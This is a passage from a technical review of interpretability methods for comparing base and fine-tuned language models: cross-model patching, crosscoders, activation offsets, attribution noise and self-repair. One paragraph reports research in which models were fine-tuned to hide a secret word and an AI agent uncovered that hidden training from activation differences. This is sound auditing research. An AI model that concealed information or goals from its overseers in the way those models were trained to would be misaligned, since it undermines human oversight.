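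*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises differences in directions that later layers never use. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the hybrid to reproduce the receiver's activations in the layers after the join. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) holds that two representations are functionally similar only if good maps exist in both directions. In the landmark example, a map from city to language is easy to find, but no map can recover the city from the language.

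Success with a fitted map also isn't evidence that fine-tuning preserved anything in particular, because such maps can work between models that have no starting weights in common. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, learned linear maps (with a constant term) from smaller language models to larger ones. A direction that steered Gemma-2B towards talking about dogs did the same in Gemma-9B after mapping. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used such maps to move whole dictionaries of features between models of different sizes. The natural first test for a base model and its fine-tune is therefore to patch activations from one into the other without any map, which should work only if the models share coordinates.

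### Evidence from feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can test whether the directions in the residual stream have moved. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. If fine-tuning had rotated the stream, a dictionary learned from the base model would approximate the fine-tuned model's activations badly.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the base Gemma 2 9B model also work on its instruction-tuned version. They had the tuned model write 1,024 responses and replaced its activations with an SAE's reconstructions. The base model's SAEs harmed the tuned model's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the tuned model, but left more of the variance in its activations unexplained. The researchers suggest that tuning mostly changes the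 strength of existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token.

This is good evidence against a large rotation in that pair. It is less direct evidence of compatibility, because the reconstructed activations went back into the tuned model. The old directions still describe the tuned model's activations, but the test didn't check whether the base model's later layers could use those activations.

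A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a single activation $f_j$ for a given text but a separate direction in each model:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The usual way to classify a latent is by the lengths of its two directions:

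$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues call a latent shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they found that the original training method makes too many latents look chat-only. Most of the 3,176 latents that looked chat-only were also present in the base model. This happens because the method penalises the length of every direction. If a feature is weaker in the base model, training can shrink its base direction to zero, or use other latents to represent the feature in the base model. BatchTopK, which limits how many latents are active and doesn't penalise length directly, largely avoided the problem.

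Most of the chat-only latents that survived were easy to interpret. Some respond to requests the model should refuse, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% are active mainly on the template tokens that mark the turns of a chat. Even the surviving latents may not be new, since a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature created by tuning from an old feature that now responds to different text.

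A shared latent doesn't guarantee that activations will transfer either. Latents are classified using only the lengths of their two decoder vectors, one for each model. In the rotated example, both features would have equal lengths in the two models and so count as shared. Crosscoders don't need the models to have common coordinates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains them on unrelated models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The angle between a latent's two vectors would be a better indicator of compatibility than the ratio of their lengths.

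Minder and colleagues also built a hybrid by replacing the base version of every latent with the chat version in the base model's middle-layer activations, then running the rest of the chat model on the result. Over whole responses, this closed 59% of the gap between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. Over nine tokens near the start, it closed 78%. But swapping in only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct worked slightly better over whole responses, so the crosscoder misses much of what chat tuning changed. The experiment also doesn't show whether the base model could use the new features, because the upper layers were the chat model's.

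### A constant offset can carry a behaviour

Even if the coordinates match, a successful transplant may involve no computation about the prompt. Suppose training adds the same vector $b$ to the activations at some site whatever the text:

$$h_{\text{donor}}(x) = h_{\text{receiver}}(x) + b$$

Patching the donor's activation into the receiver adds $b$. If $b$ pushes the model towards answering in German, the receiver will answer in German, and the transfer fraction can be as high as 1. The patch would add the same $b$ even if the donor had been run on a weather report instead of the question.

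Minder, Slocum and colleagues found such offsets in 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Some were trained on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice, and others were trained to hide a secret word. For each of the first five tokens, the researchers averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over 10,000 unrelated web texts. They then scaled one of these averages and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts, such as a request for a joke, and the answers began to resemble the training data. An AI agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that had 50 prompts but not the results did so in 39%.

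To test what the offset does for the fine-tuned model, they replaced its activations along the offset with the original model's. Predictions on the training data got worse, as expected if the model was using the offset. On ordinary text, predictions improved for a Qwen model and a Llama model, which suggests that the offset is a kind of overfitting. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts training data greatly reduced the offset, and chat tuning left little or no such offset. The problem therefore seems to be greatest in narrow fine-tunes, which researchers often choose for transplant experiments because the change in behaviour is clear.

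These experiments steered the fine-tuned models, so they don't show that an offset can install the behaviour in the original model. The medical-advice experiment in Qwen2.5-7B comes closer, because adding the average difference to the original model almost installed the bad behaviour, at least on multiple-choice questions. Loos and Eberle also found that habits generally transfer to the base model and skills mostly don't. We would expect this if many transplants worked through offsets, although they didn't test that explanation.

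An offset is easy to test for. The difference between donor and receiver on a prompt splits into an average and a remainder:

$$\delta(x) = \bar\delta + \big(\delta(x) - \bar\delta\big)$$

A researcher can compute $\bar\delta$ on unrelated text, add only that vector to the receiver, and compare the result with the full patch. If the two work equally well, the transplant has shown that the receiver responds to a constant vector. In the boxes task, a constant vector could not have given Llama the information that Box F holds the apple, but it might have weakened signals that favour wrong objects. Replacing each head's change with its average would have shown how much of the improvement came from weakening those signals.

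### States the receiver never normally meets

A transplant can also give the expected answer by an abnormal route. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how this can happen in a tiny network. Its states have four numbers, and three units read them. The network answers "A" if any unit is active. The third unit computes

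$$h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$$

and is active only if the result is positive. On the network's normal states for class A the result is 0, and on those for class B it is −1 or −2, so the unit is never active.

Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class B state $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit's sum is then $0.5$, and the answer changes to "A", as intended. But the third unit is the only active one, and no normal input activates it. A researcher who saw only the answer would think the patch had used the network's ordinary way of recognising class A.

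Such a patch can also look harmless in one context but change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class and a number representing the context. The patched state gave the intended answer in most contexts, but in some it gave the third class, which the network would not normally have chosen there.

States of this kind are common. Grant and colleagues found that average-difference patches, SAE reconstructions and the price-range swaps in Alpaca all produced activations measurably different from the models' normal ones. Patching only some coordinates makes this almost unavoidable. If normal states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. A cross-model patch of one head or a few directions combines states in the same way,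 but the two parts come from different models. This could be one reason some of Laubrock's hybrids scored outside the range of both parents.

An unusual state isn't always a problem. Adding $v$ to a state $h$ doesn't change the output of later weights $W$ if $Wv = 0$, because then $W(h + v) = Wh$. A successful transplant also requires some departure from normal. If training improved the encoding of negated statements in OLMo 2, the improved states must differ from those the base model usually produces. Grant and colleagues therefore hold that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. An unusual state is a more serious objection to "the base model's circuit normally works this way" than to "this patch changes the answer".

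In the Alpaca experiment, they also tried to make the patched states more normal by adding a penalty that pulled each one towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. A small penalty reduced the distance without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy, so that accuracy didn't depend on the most abnormal states. In a small synthetic task, alignments whose patched states were further from normal generally worked worse on new classes. They acknowledge that making the states more normal only reduces the risk, because a small departure can still activate an unused pathway.

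### Controls and a deciding result

Most of these problems can be tested for with the same two models.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Patch on prompts that both models already answer alike | If the answers get worse, the encodings don't match or the mixture does damage |
| Patch in both directions | A rotated stream should cause trouble both ways, while an AND or OR arrangement can affect one direction only |
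| Add random changes of the same length as the real one | Whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| Patch the same site during unrelated tasks | General damage, or a general improvement that has nothing to do with the circuit |
| Add only the average difference, computed on unrelated text | A constant offset |

The first of these should be routine, because without it a mismatch in encoding is hard to distinguish from a missing mechanism. Dalton used a version of it for Olmo-3. It is informative only at sites where the receiving checkpoint still has relevant computation left to do.

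Random changes are a weaker control than they seem. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, a random direction has on average only 1% of its squared length inside any particular set of 41 dimensions. If later layers mostly use those dimensions, the random patch will do almost nothing, and any real patch will seem effective by comparison. Minder, Slocum and colleagues avoided this by using the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat text, which is more likely to lie in directions the model uses. Scaling this difference to the length of the real change would make the comparison fairer.

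When a direct patch fails, the next test is to swap activations at the same site in both directions, on prompts where the models agree. If the answers stay intact, incompatible encodings are an unlikely explanation, and the site probably lacks the new behaviour or needs another change to go with it. If the answers get worse, the next step is to fit a rotation by direct matching on unrelated text, freeze it, and repeat the original patch on new prompts. Success would support the algorithm view, because the base model could use the donor's information once it was in the right coordinates. Another failure would be inconclusive, since a rotation can't correct every difference in encoding.

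After a direct patch succeeds, the most informative follow-up is to give the two models different prompts, such as the two sums in the carry example, and move only the carry from the donor to the receiver. If the receiver then gives the answer the algorithm predicts, that is strong evidence that its later layers can use the donor's carry. An offset couldn't explain the result, because it would push every sum the same way whether or not the donor had a carry.

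## Whether attribution scores from two checkpoints can be compared

An attribution score may be higher in the fine-tuned checkpoint because the head or edge now does more, which is how supporters of the component view read it. The score may also be higher because the prompts suit that checkpoint better, because all the checkpoint's outputs have grown, or because the estimate is noisy. Some of these influences push scores in a predictable direction, so researchers can correct for them. To measure the noise, they have to analyse the same model twice.

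### Prompts that suit one checkpoint better

Prompt format alone can make training appear to have added a behaviour. Gupta and colleagues saw hint-following rise with training when they tested in chat format, but mostly not in plain text. Most of their base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, so there are few correct answers for a hint to change. An attribution study in chat format would have the same problem, because a base model that can't do the task has little behaviour for the scores to explain. Comparing the checkpoints on plain text, which both can process, avoids this. Comparing the tuned model's scores in plain text and in chat format then shows the template's effect with the weights held fixed.

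Even when the prompts have the same format, the two checkpoints will get different ones right. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference whenever the model solves a prompt, and nothing when it fails. If the base model solves 60% of prompts and the fine-tuned model solves 90%, the head's average score rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The head looks 50% stronger after fine-tuning, although its effect on each solved prompt is the same.

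The usual remedy is to keep only the prompts that both models answer correctly. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, did this for four pairs of models of about seven billion parameters, before and after further training, and also matched the lengths of the two models' answers. Keeping only shared correct prompts biases the comparison towards finding a preserved circuit, because it discards the prompts on which training made the difference. In the boxes task, Llama got 66% of prompts right and Goat 82%, so both were right on somewhere between 48% and 66% of them. A comparison on those prompts alone would miss the 16-point gain it was meant to explain. It is better to score the prompts that only the fine-tuned model gets right separately. The shared set also changes with every pair of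 models, so averages from different pairs aren't directly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues scored each model's edges using that model's loss on the solution it had generated, so the two models also processed different text after the question. Giving both models the same solution would remove this difference, but at least one of them would then be processing text it wouldn't have generated.

### Confidence changes every score at once

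Training can make a model more confident without changing how it chooses. The table shows the effect of doubling all the logits of a model that is choosing between two names, which one could do by doubling the output matrix. The probability is for the right name, considering only those two names.

| | Original | All logits doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, intact | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Logit difference, one edge patched | 2.4 | 4.8 |
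| Edge's score, by logit difference | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Edge's score, by probability | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Edge's score, as a share of the logit difference | 20% | 20% |

Doubling a model's logits leaves its ranking of tokens unchanged, but it doubles an edge's importance as measured by logit difference and can cut its importance as measured by probability to about a sixth. Two teams using different metrics could therefore report opposite changes for the same pair of checkpoints. The list of highest-scoring edges by logit difference stays the same, since every edge's score doubles. However, a search that keeps every edge above a fixed logit score would return a larger circuit for the more confident model.

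Dividing each score by the total change in the output between the clean and corrupted prompts can make scores from two checkpoints comparable. This works badly when the total change is close to zero, as it may be in a base model that can hardly do the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports an extreme case, a box-tracking task on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored almost the same with every component ablated as with none ablated. On that task, two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness, made from resampled prompts, could differ by about 122 percentage points.

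Dividing by the total also assumes that all edge scores grow in proportion. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that they don't, at least across prompts within one model. The paper uses conductance, a gradient-based score that sums to the total change in the output across any set of edges that is necessary and sufficient to produce that output. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on three tasks, the highest-scoring edges supplied most of the increase on prompts where the total was larger, while the minor edges changed little.

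If the same is true between checkpoints, a more confident checkpoint will seem to have a more concentrated circuit even after the correction. Researchers can check this by comparing the checkpoints on prompts where the total change is about the same size in both.

### Gradients that miss a stronger head

Fine-tuning can strengthen a head so much that its attention saturates, which can make the head look weaker in the attribution scores. If a head divides its attention between two tokens and the correct token's attention score is higher by $s$, that token's share of the attention is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose $s$ is 2 in the base model and 6 in the fine-tuned one, and patching an edge from the corrupted prompt lowers $s$ to 0 in both. EAP multiplies the change in $s$ by the slope of $\sigma$ on the clean prompt. EAP-IG with five steps uses the average of five slopes between the clean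 and corrupted values instead.

| Drop in attention to the right token | Base, $s = 2$ | Fine-tuned, $s = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of the patch | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| EAP estimate | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| EAP-IG estimate, five steps | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The real effect grows by about 30%, but the EAP score falls to a fourteenth of its former size and the EAP-IG score stays the same. More integration steps would bring the EAP-IG score closer to the real effect, but the only sure remedy is to patch the top-ranked edges in both checkpoints and measure the effect directly. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, checked gradient-based scores against exact patching of single edges on a graph small enough to make this practical. When comparing two checkpoints, the edges to check first are those that rank high in one and low in the other.

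### Corrupted prompts that disturb one model more

An attribution score measures the effect of moving from a clean prompt to a corrupted one, so it depends on how strongly the corruption affects the checkpoint. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between them was most variable at a strength of about 0.2. If fine-tuning makes a model more resistant to noise, its circuit at a given noise strength may differ from the base model's for that reason alone.

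The resulting bias can be in either direction. Researchers can limit it by giving both checkpoints the same pairs of prompts and the same target words, as Pandere and colleagues did with their facts about athletes and capitals. They can also keep only the pairs for which the corruption changes both models' answers, and repeat the comparison with another kind of corruption.

### Fixed cut-offs and a changing spread

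Fine-tuning can also change how many edges a behaviour depends on. Suppose it depends on 50 edges in the base model, and on only 25 of those after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's top 50 edges will include those 25, plus 25 others that hardly matter and are there more or less by chance. The two models' top-50 lists then share about 25 edges, which gives a Jaccard overlap of about 25/75, or 0.33.

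If training instead spreads the behaviour evenly over 100 edges, including the original 50, the top 50 are an arbitrary half of those 100 and again share about 25 with the base model's list. In both cases the overlap is just above 0.3, the threshold below which Pandere and colleagues would have described the change as rewiring, even though the first model uses no new edges and the second still uses all the original ones.

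Both kinds of change occur. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar studied four tasks in eight models. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved the number of edges in the circuits that EAP-IG needed to preserve the task. The participation ratio, an estimate of how many edges effectively share the attribution, fell to 0.76 of its starting value, with a fall in 23 of the 32 combinations of task and model. For scores $s_e$ it is usually defined as

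$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_e |s_e|\right)^2}{\sum_e s_e^2}$$

which gives 10 for ten equal scores and 1 if a single edge has all the attribution.

Senthil Kumar's main method concentrates a behaviour on purpose. It repeatedly removes the weakest edges and trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through those that remain. The resulting circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the circuit shrank from 61 heads to 24. Yet the median share of a condensed circuit's edges that already belonged to the original model's circuit was 100%. A circuit wholly contained in one 8.1 times its size has a Jaccard overlap of only 0.12 with it. By that number alone, training that aimed to keep the outputs the same would look like an almost complete replacement. (Senthil Kumar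 notes that the high containment doesn't prove the computation is unchanged either, because the weights have moved.)

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In DeepSeek-Math, on solutions cut off at a tenth of their average length, the mean size of the edge scores rose from 0.00110 to 0.00131. Kurtosis, which is high when a few scores are far larger than the rest, fell from 357 to 223. Most settings for the three pairs trained with reinforcement learning showed similar changes, while a pair trained on preferences showed no consistent increase in size. Multiplying every score by the same number could explain the rise in the mean but not the fall in kurtosis, because it leaves kurtosis unchanged.

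It is less clear what the spread shows about the mechanism. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, object that Zhang and colleagues' statistics describe the size and spread of the scores without showing which components the improvement depends on. They measure this dependence by scaling each layer's attention or MLP output slightly up or down and recording the effect on the probability of a correct solution. They prove that the two can differ, but their proof concerns the size of a component's output, whereas an EAP score already includes the output's estimated effect on the loss. The more relevant part of their objection is that a model's loss on its own text need not track the reward it gained from training.

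To allow for a change in spread, researchers can add edges to each checkpoint's circuit until both circuits reach the same faithfulness, then report the fraction of each circuit's edges that also appear in the other. In the invented examples, this gives circuits of 50 and 25 edges, or 50 and 100. In both cases the smaller circuit lies wholly inside the larger one, which describes their relationship much better than an overlap of 0.33.

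### Repeating the analysis on an unchanged model

All these corrections assume that measuring a model's scores again would give the same results. Méloux and colleagues tested this for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used the name task, subject–verb agreement, and a task that asks for a year later than the one in the prompt. For each, they made 100 new data sets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit in each data set.

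Méloux and colleagues found that two circuits from the same model had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561 when they resampled the data. The average was 0.790 with new data sets of the same kind and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The lower overlap from resampling alone is surprising, but the averages don't cover the same tasks, because they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. Llama's circuits varied more than GPT-2's, and instruction tuning made little difference to circuit stability.

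Attribution scores vary from prompt to prompt partly because an edge's effect in the model does. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average. EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average. A short list of the highest-scoring edges can therefore easily change when a few prompts are replaced.

Analysis settings had an even larger effect. In the tuned Llama model, two versions of the method produced name-task circuits with an overlap of 0.071. The circuits had only nine and six edges, so this overlap means they shared one edge out of 14. Each also gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts. Because these circuits barely work, their disagreement is a weaker argument against circuit discovery than disagreement between good circuits would be.

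Wu, Tonin and Cevher separated three sources of variation, including resampling variance, which they measured by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. In four models and three tasks, replacing EAP-IG's scores with conductance raised the overlap between circuits or left it about the same. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change, whereas conductance multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step and adds the results. If an activation rises from 0 to 1 entirely in the first of two steps, while the gradient is 2 and then 0, conductance gives its real contribution of 2, but EAP-IG gives 1. So some of the instability comes from how the scores are estimated, and a better estimate can reduce it.

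Variance from rephrasing prompts was harder to remove. One study found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the prompts fell into two groups by template. Circuits overlapped heavily within a group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Méloux and colleagues report much higher overlap for paraphrases, which may be compatible with this result because they searched for one circuit per data set. If the mix of templates stays similar, the average circuit can be stable even though no single prompt uses it. In a comparison of checkpoints, a different mix of templates could therefore look like an effect of training.

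*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed that word-copying circuits with different edges can still have the same function. Wu, Tonin and Cevher report that the same circuit can also have opposite effects on different sentences. When they patched a circuit that had encouraged plural verbs on one sentence, it encouraged singular verbs on another.

The third source, variation between individual prompts, is mostly harmless. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.27 relative to the full model's effect, and larger circuits had errors of up to about 80. Errors that large come from dividing by a full-model effect close to zero. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the relative error is 20 but the gap is only 0.2. With effects of 0.8 and 0.5, the relative error is 0.375 but the gap is larger, at 0.3. A base model with a weak version of a behaviour will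 have near-zero effects on more prompts, so its circuit can look less faithful than the fine-tuned model's for this reason alone.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

Two careful analysts could find very different circuits for the same task in the same model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, combined the choices that published code offers for the name task in GPT-2 small: six ways of scoring edges, seven kinds of ablation, up to four corruptions, four measures of success, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five samples of prompts. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit. The median Jaccard overlap between pairs of these circuits was 4%.

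Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers perform the computation and how widely it is distributed. Two analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The two most common statements contradicted each other, since one placed the computation in the early layers and the other in the late ones. Requiring every analysis to use the same measure of success lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%.

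Much of the disagreement reflects circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap above 0.001 with one of 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, which is still a lot for a claim about where in the model a behaviour happens.

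The circuits didn't behave alike either. Pairs of circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than expected by chance, given their accuracies. Little agreement is expected from the smallest circuits, which were right only about half the time, but the larger, more accurate circuits also made their mistakes on different prompts.

Using the same settings for both checkpoints can avoid most of this disagreement, so the 4% figure isn't the right noise floor for such a comparison. The figure is still a reason to repeat the comparison under other reasonable settings, because a conclusion that training changed the circuit may hold for one kind of ablation and not for another. Mahale tested one model and one task, so the size of the problem for other models and tasks is unknown.

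### Keeping only the edges that survive

If many of the edges in a circuit depend on the sample of prompts, researchers could leave those edges out. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this by voting. They delete each prompt with probability $p$, run the search on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and stays out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, these decisions will hold after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

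$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Their default for image classifiers, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, gives $r = 1$. Larger data sets allow more deletion and therefore stronger guarantees, which covered up to 59 changes in their experiments.

With EAP-IG as the underlying search in GPT-2 small, the method kept accuracy at 100% on three tasks with 38–75% fewer edges. This answers part of Méloux and colleagues' criticism, since the behaviour evidently did not depend on the unstable edges. The method would also help compare checkpoints. An edge would count as a difference only if it were certified present in one checkpoint and certified absent in the other, and abstentions would count neither for nor against a difference.

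The guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the measure, the ablation or the scoring method. If saturation makes EAP give an edge too low a score, the vote will exclude that edge almost every time, and the resulting circuit will be wrong even though it is stable. A circuit that stays stable when a few prompts are replaced may also change under an entirely new set.

### The overlap of a checkpoint with itself

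Suppose a researcher draws two separate sets of prompts and finds a circuit in each checkpoint on each set. Call the base model's circuits $A_1$ and $A_2$ and the fine-tuned model's $B_1$ and $B_2$. There are two averages to compare:

$$J_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(A_1, A_2) + J(B_1, B_2)\big], \qquad J_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(A_1, B_2) + J(A_2, B_1)\big]$$

If training changed nothing that affects the search, all four circuits come from repeated analyses of the same thing, and the two averages, $J_{\text{cross}}$ and $J_{\text{self}}$, should be equal apart from chance. The evidence for a change is therefore how far $J_{\text{cross}}$ falls below $J_{\text{self}}$. How far it falls below 1 is little evidence of one, because $J_{\text{cross}}$ would be below 1 even if the model were unchanged.

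If the base and fine-tuned circuits have 100 edges each and share 75, they have 125 distinct edges between them and an overlap of 75/125, or 0.60. Suppose that two analyses of the same model produce circuits that share 76 or 77 edges on average, an overlap of about 0.62. Then 23 or 24 edges would differ without any training, compared with the 25 that differ between the checkpoints, so the 0.60 overlap doesn't show that fine-tuning changed a quarter of the circuit. It would be good evidence of a real change if the two analyses of the same model had an overlap of 0.95, which corresponds to 97 or 98 shared edges.

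Researchers usually run both checkpoints on the same prompts, which gives both circuits some of the same sampling errors and raises their overlap. Comparing this raised overlap with a self-overlap from two different sets of prompts would hide real changes, so $J_{\text{cross}}$ pairs $A_1$ with $B_2$ instead of $B_1$.

Fixed thresholds don't account for all this. Pandere and colleagues required an edge overlap of 0.6 to call a circuit preserved, but in Méloux and colleagues' resampling experiment, circuits from the same unchanged model overlapped by less than that on average. Noise could therefore have strongly affected the overlaps that Pandere and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, tasks and circuit sizes, so measuring the effect would require repeated analyses of Pandere and colleagues' own models. Owusu and colleagues also compared two circuits within one checkpoint,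 which is closer to the right baseline, although one circuit was for low numbers and the other for high numbers.

High self-overlap isn't enough either if random circuits would score nearly as high. When Sheng and Fu repeated their search on a single checkpoint of their proof-writing model, the overlap between groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80. In the version with 75% of its weights at zero, random groups of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. Interpreting a result therefore requires a lower reference point as well as an upper one. Random circuits are an easy baseline to beat, because even circuits for unrelated tasks share general-purpose parts. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline for image classifiers. It subtracts the similarity of circuits for different classes from the similarity of circuits for the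 same class in different styles of image. The equivalent for language models would be to take the overlap between the two models' circuits for the same task and subtract the overlap between the base model's circuit for that task and the fine-tuned model's circuit for another.

The same reasoning applies to weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found that the main directions of two weight updates in a small model overlapped by 0.12 to 0.13 when the training data differed, but by only 0.34 to 0.51 even when the data was the same and only the random seed changed.

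### Settling a disputed comparison

Two teams that disagree about whether fine-tuning preserved or replaced a circuit could settle the matter as follows, provided they agree on the settings before seeing any results.

1. Choose a plain-text format that both checkpoints can handle, with the same clean prompts, corrupted prompts and target words for both. Put prompts that both answer correctly in one group and prompts that only the fine-tuned model answers correctly in another.
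2. Split each group at random into two halves with the same mix of templates. Score every edge in both checkpoints on both halves, and repeat with at least 100 different splits.
3. Divide the scores by each checkpoint's total effect, leaving out prompts on which that total is close to zero. Let each circuit grow until it reaches an agreed faithfulness in its own model.
4. Compute $J_{\text{self}}$, $J_{\text{cross}}$ and containment, along with the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks.
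5. Patch the edges that differ most between the checkpoints exactly, in both models and on prompts that played no part in choosing them.
6. Repeat everything with another ablation method and another corruption.

The team that claims replacement must show that $J_{\text{cross}}$ falls clearly below $J_{\text{self}}$ under both sets of choices. It must also confirm by exact patching that the new edges matter much more in the fine-tuned model and the old ones much less. If containment is high, the circuit has grown or shrunk and the claim fails. The team that claims preservation needs more than a small gap between the two averages, because a noisy search makes the gap small whatever training did. With a self-overlap of 0.3, almost any change could go unnoticed. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum self-overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and the same minimum would make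 sense here. If neither more prompts nor a better estimator raises self-overlap to 0.8, the teams can't settle the question with lists of edges. They would have to compare whole heads or layers, or run each checkpoint's circuit in the other.

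## Whether self-repair distorts ablation comparisons

Patching a component exactly avoids the errors of gradient-based estimates, but the result still depends on the rest of the model. When a researcher removes a head, other components often change their outputs in ways that make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. Suppose removing a head lowers performance by 1.5 logits in the base model and 0.5 in the fine-tuned one. The head may be computing exactly the same thing in both models, with the difference coming from how later components respond to its removal, whereas a supporter of the component view would conclude that the head matters less after fine-tuning.

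### Direct and total effects

A head's direct effect is the part of the right answer's logit that comes straight from the head's own output:

$$DE = \frac{w^\top a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the head's output, $w$ is the output matrix's vector for the right answer, and $\sigma$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. The direct effect ignores whatever later components do with the head's output. The total effect is the change in the logit when the researcher ablates the head and lets everything after it respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

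$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

The gap can also be negative, because later components may need the head's output and do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. An ablation measures only the net effect, so a small total effect can mean either that the head does little or that the model compensates for its loss.

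### A widespread but uneven response

Wang and colleagues found the first case of self-repair in GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, but removing all three does little harm. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight other heads, known as backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

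Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the damage. The response was roughly proportional to the damage, and at layer 23 of 32 a straight line explained 92% of the variation.

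Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial and very noisy. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds,

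$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

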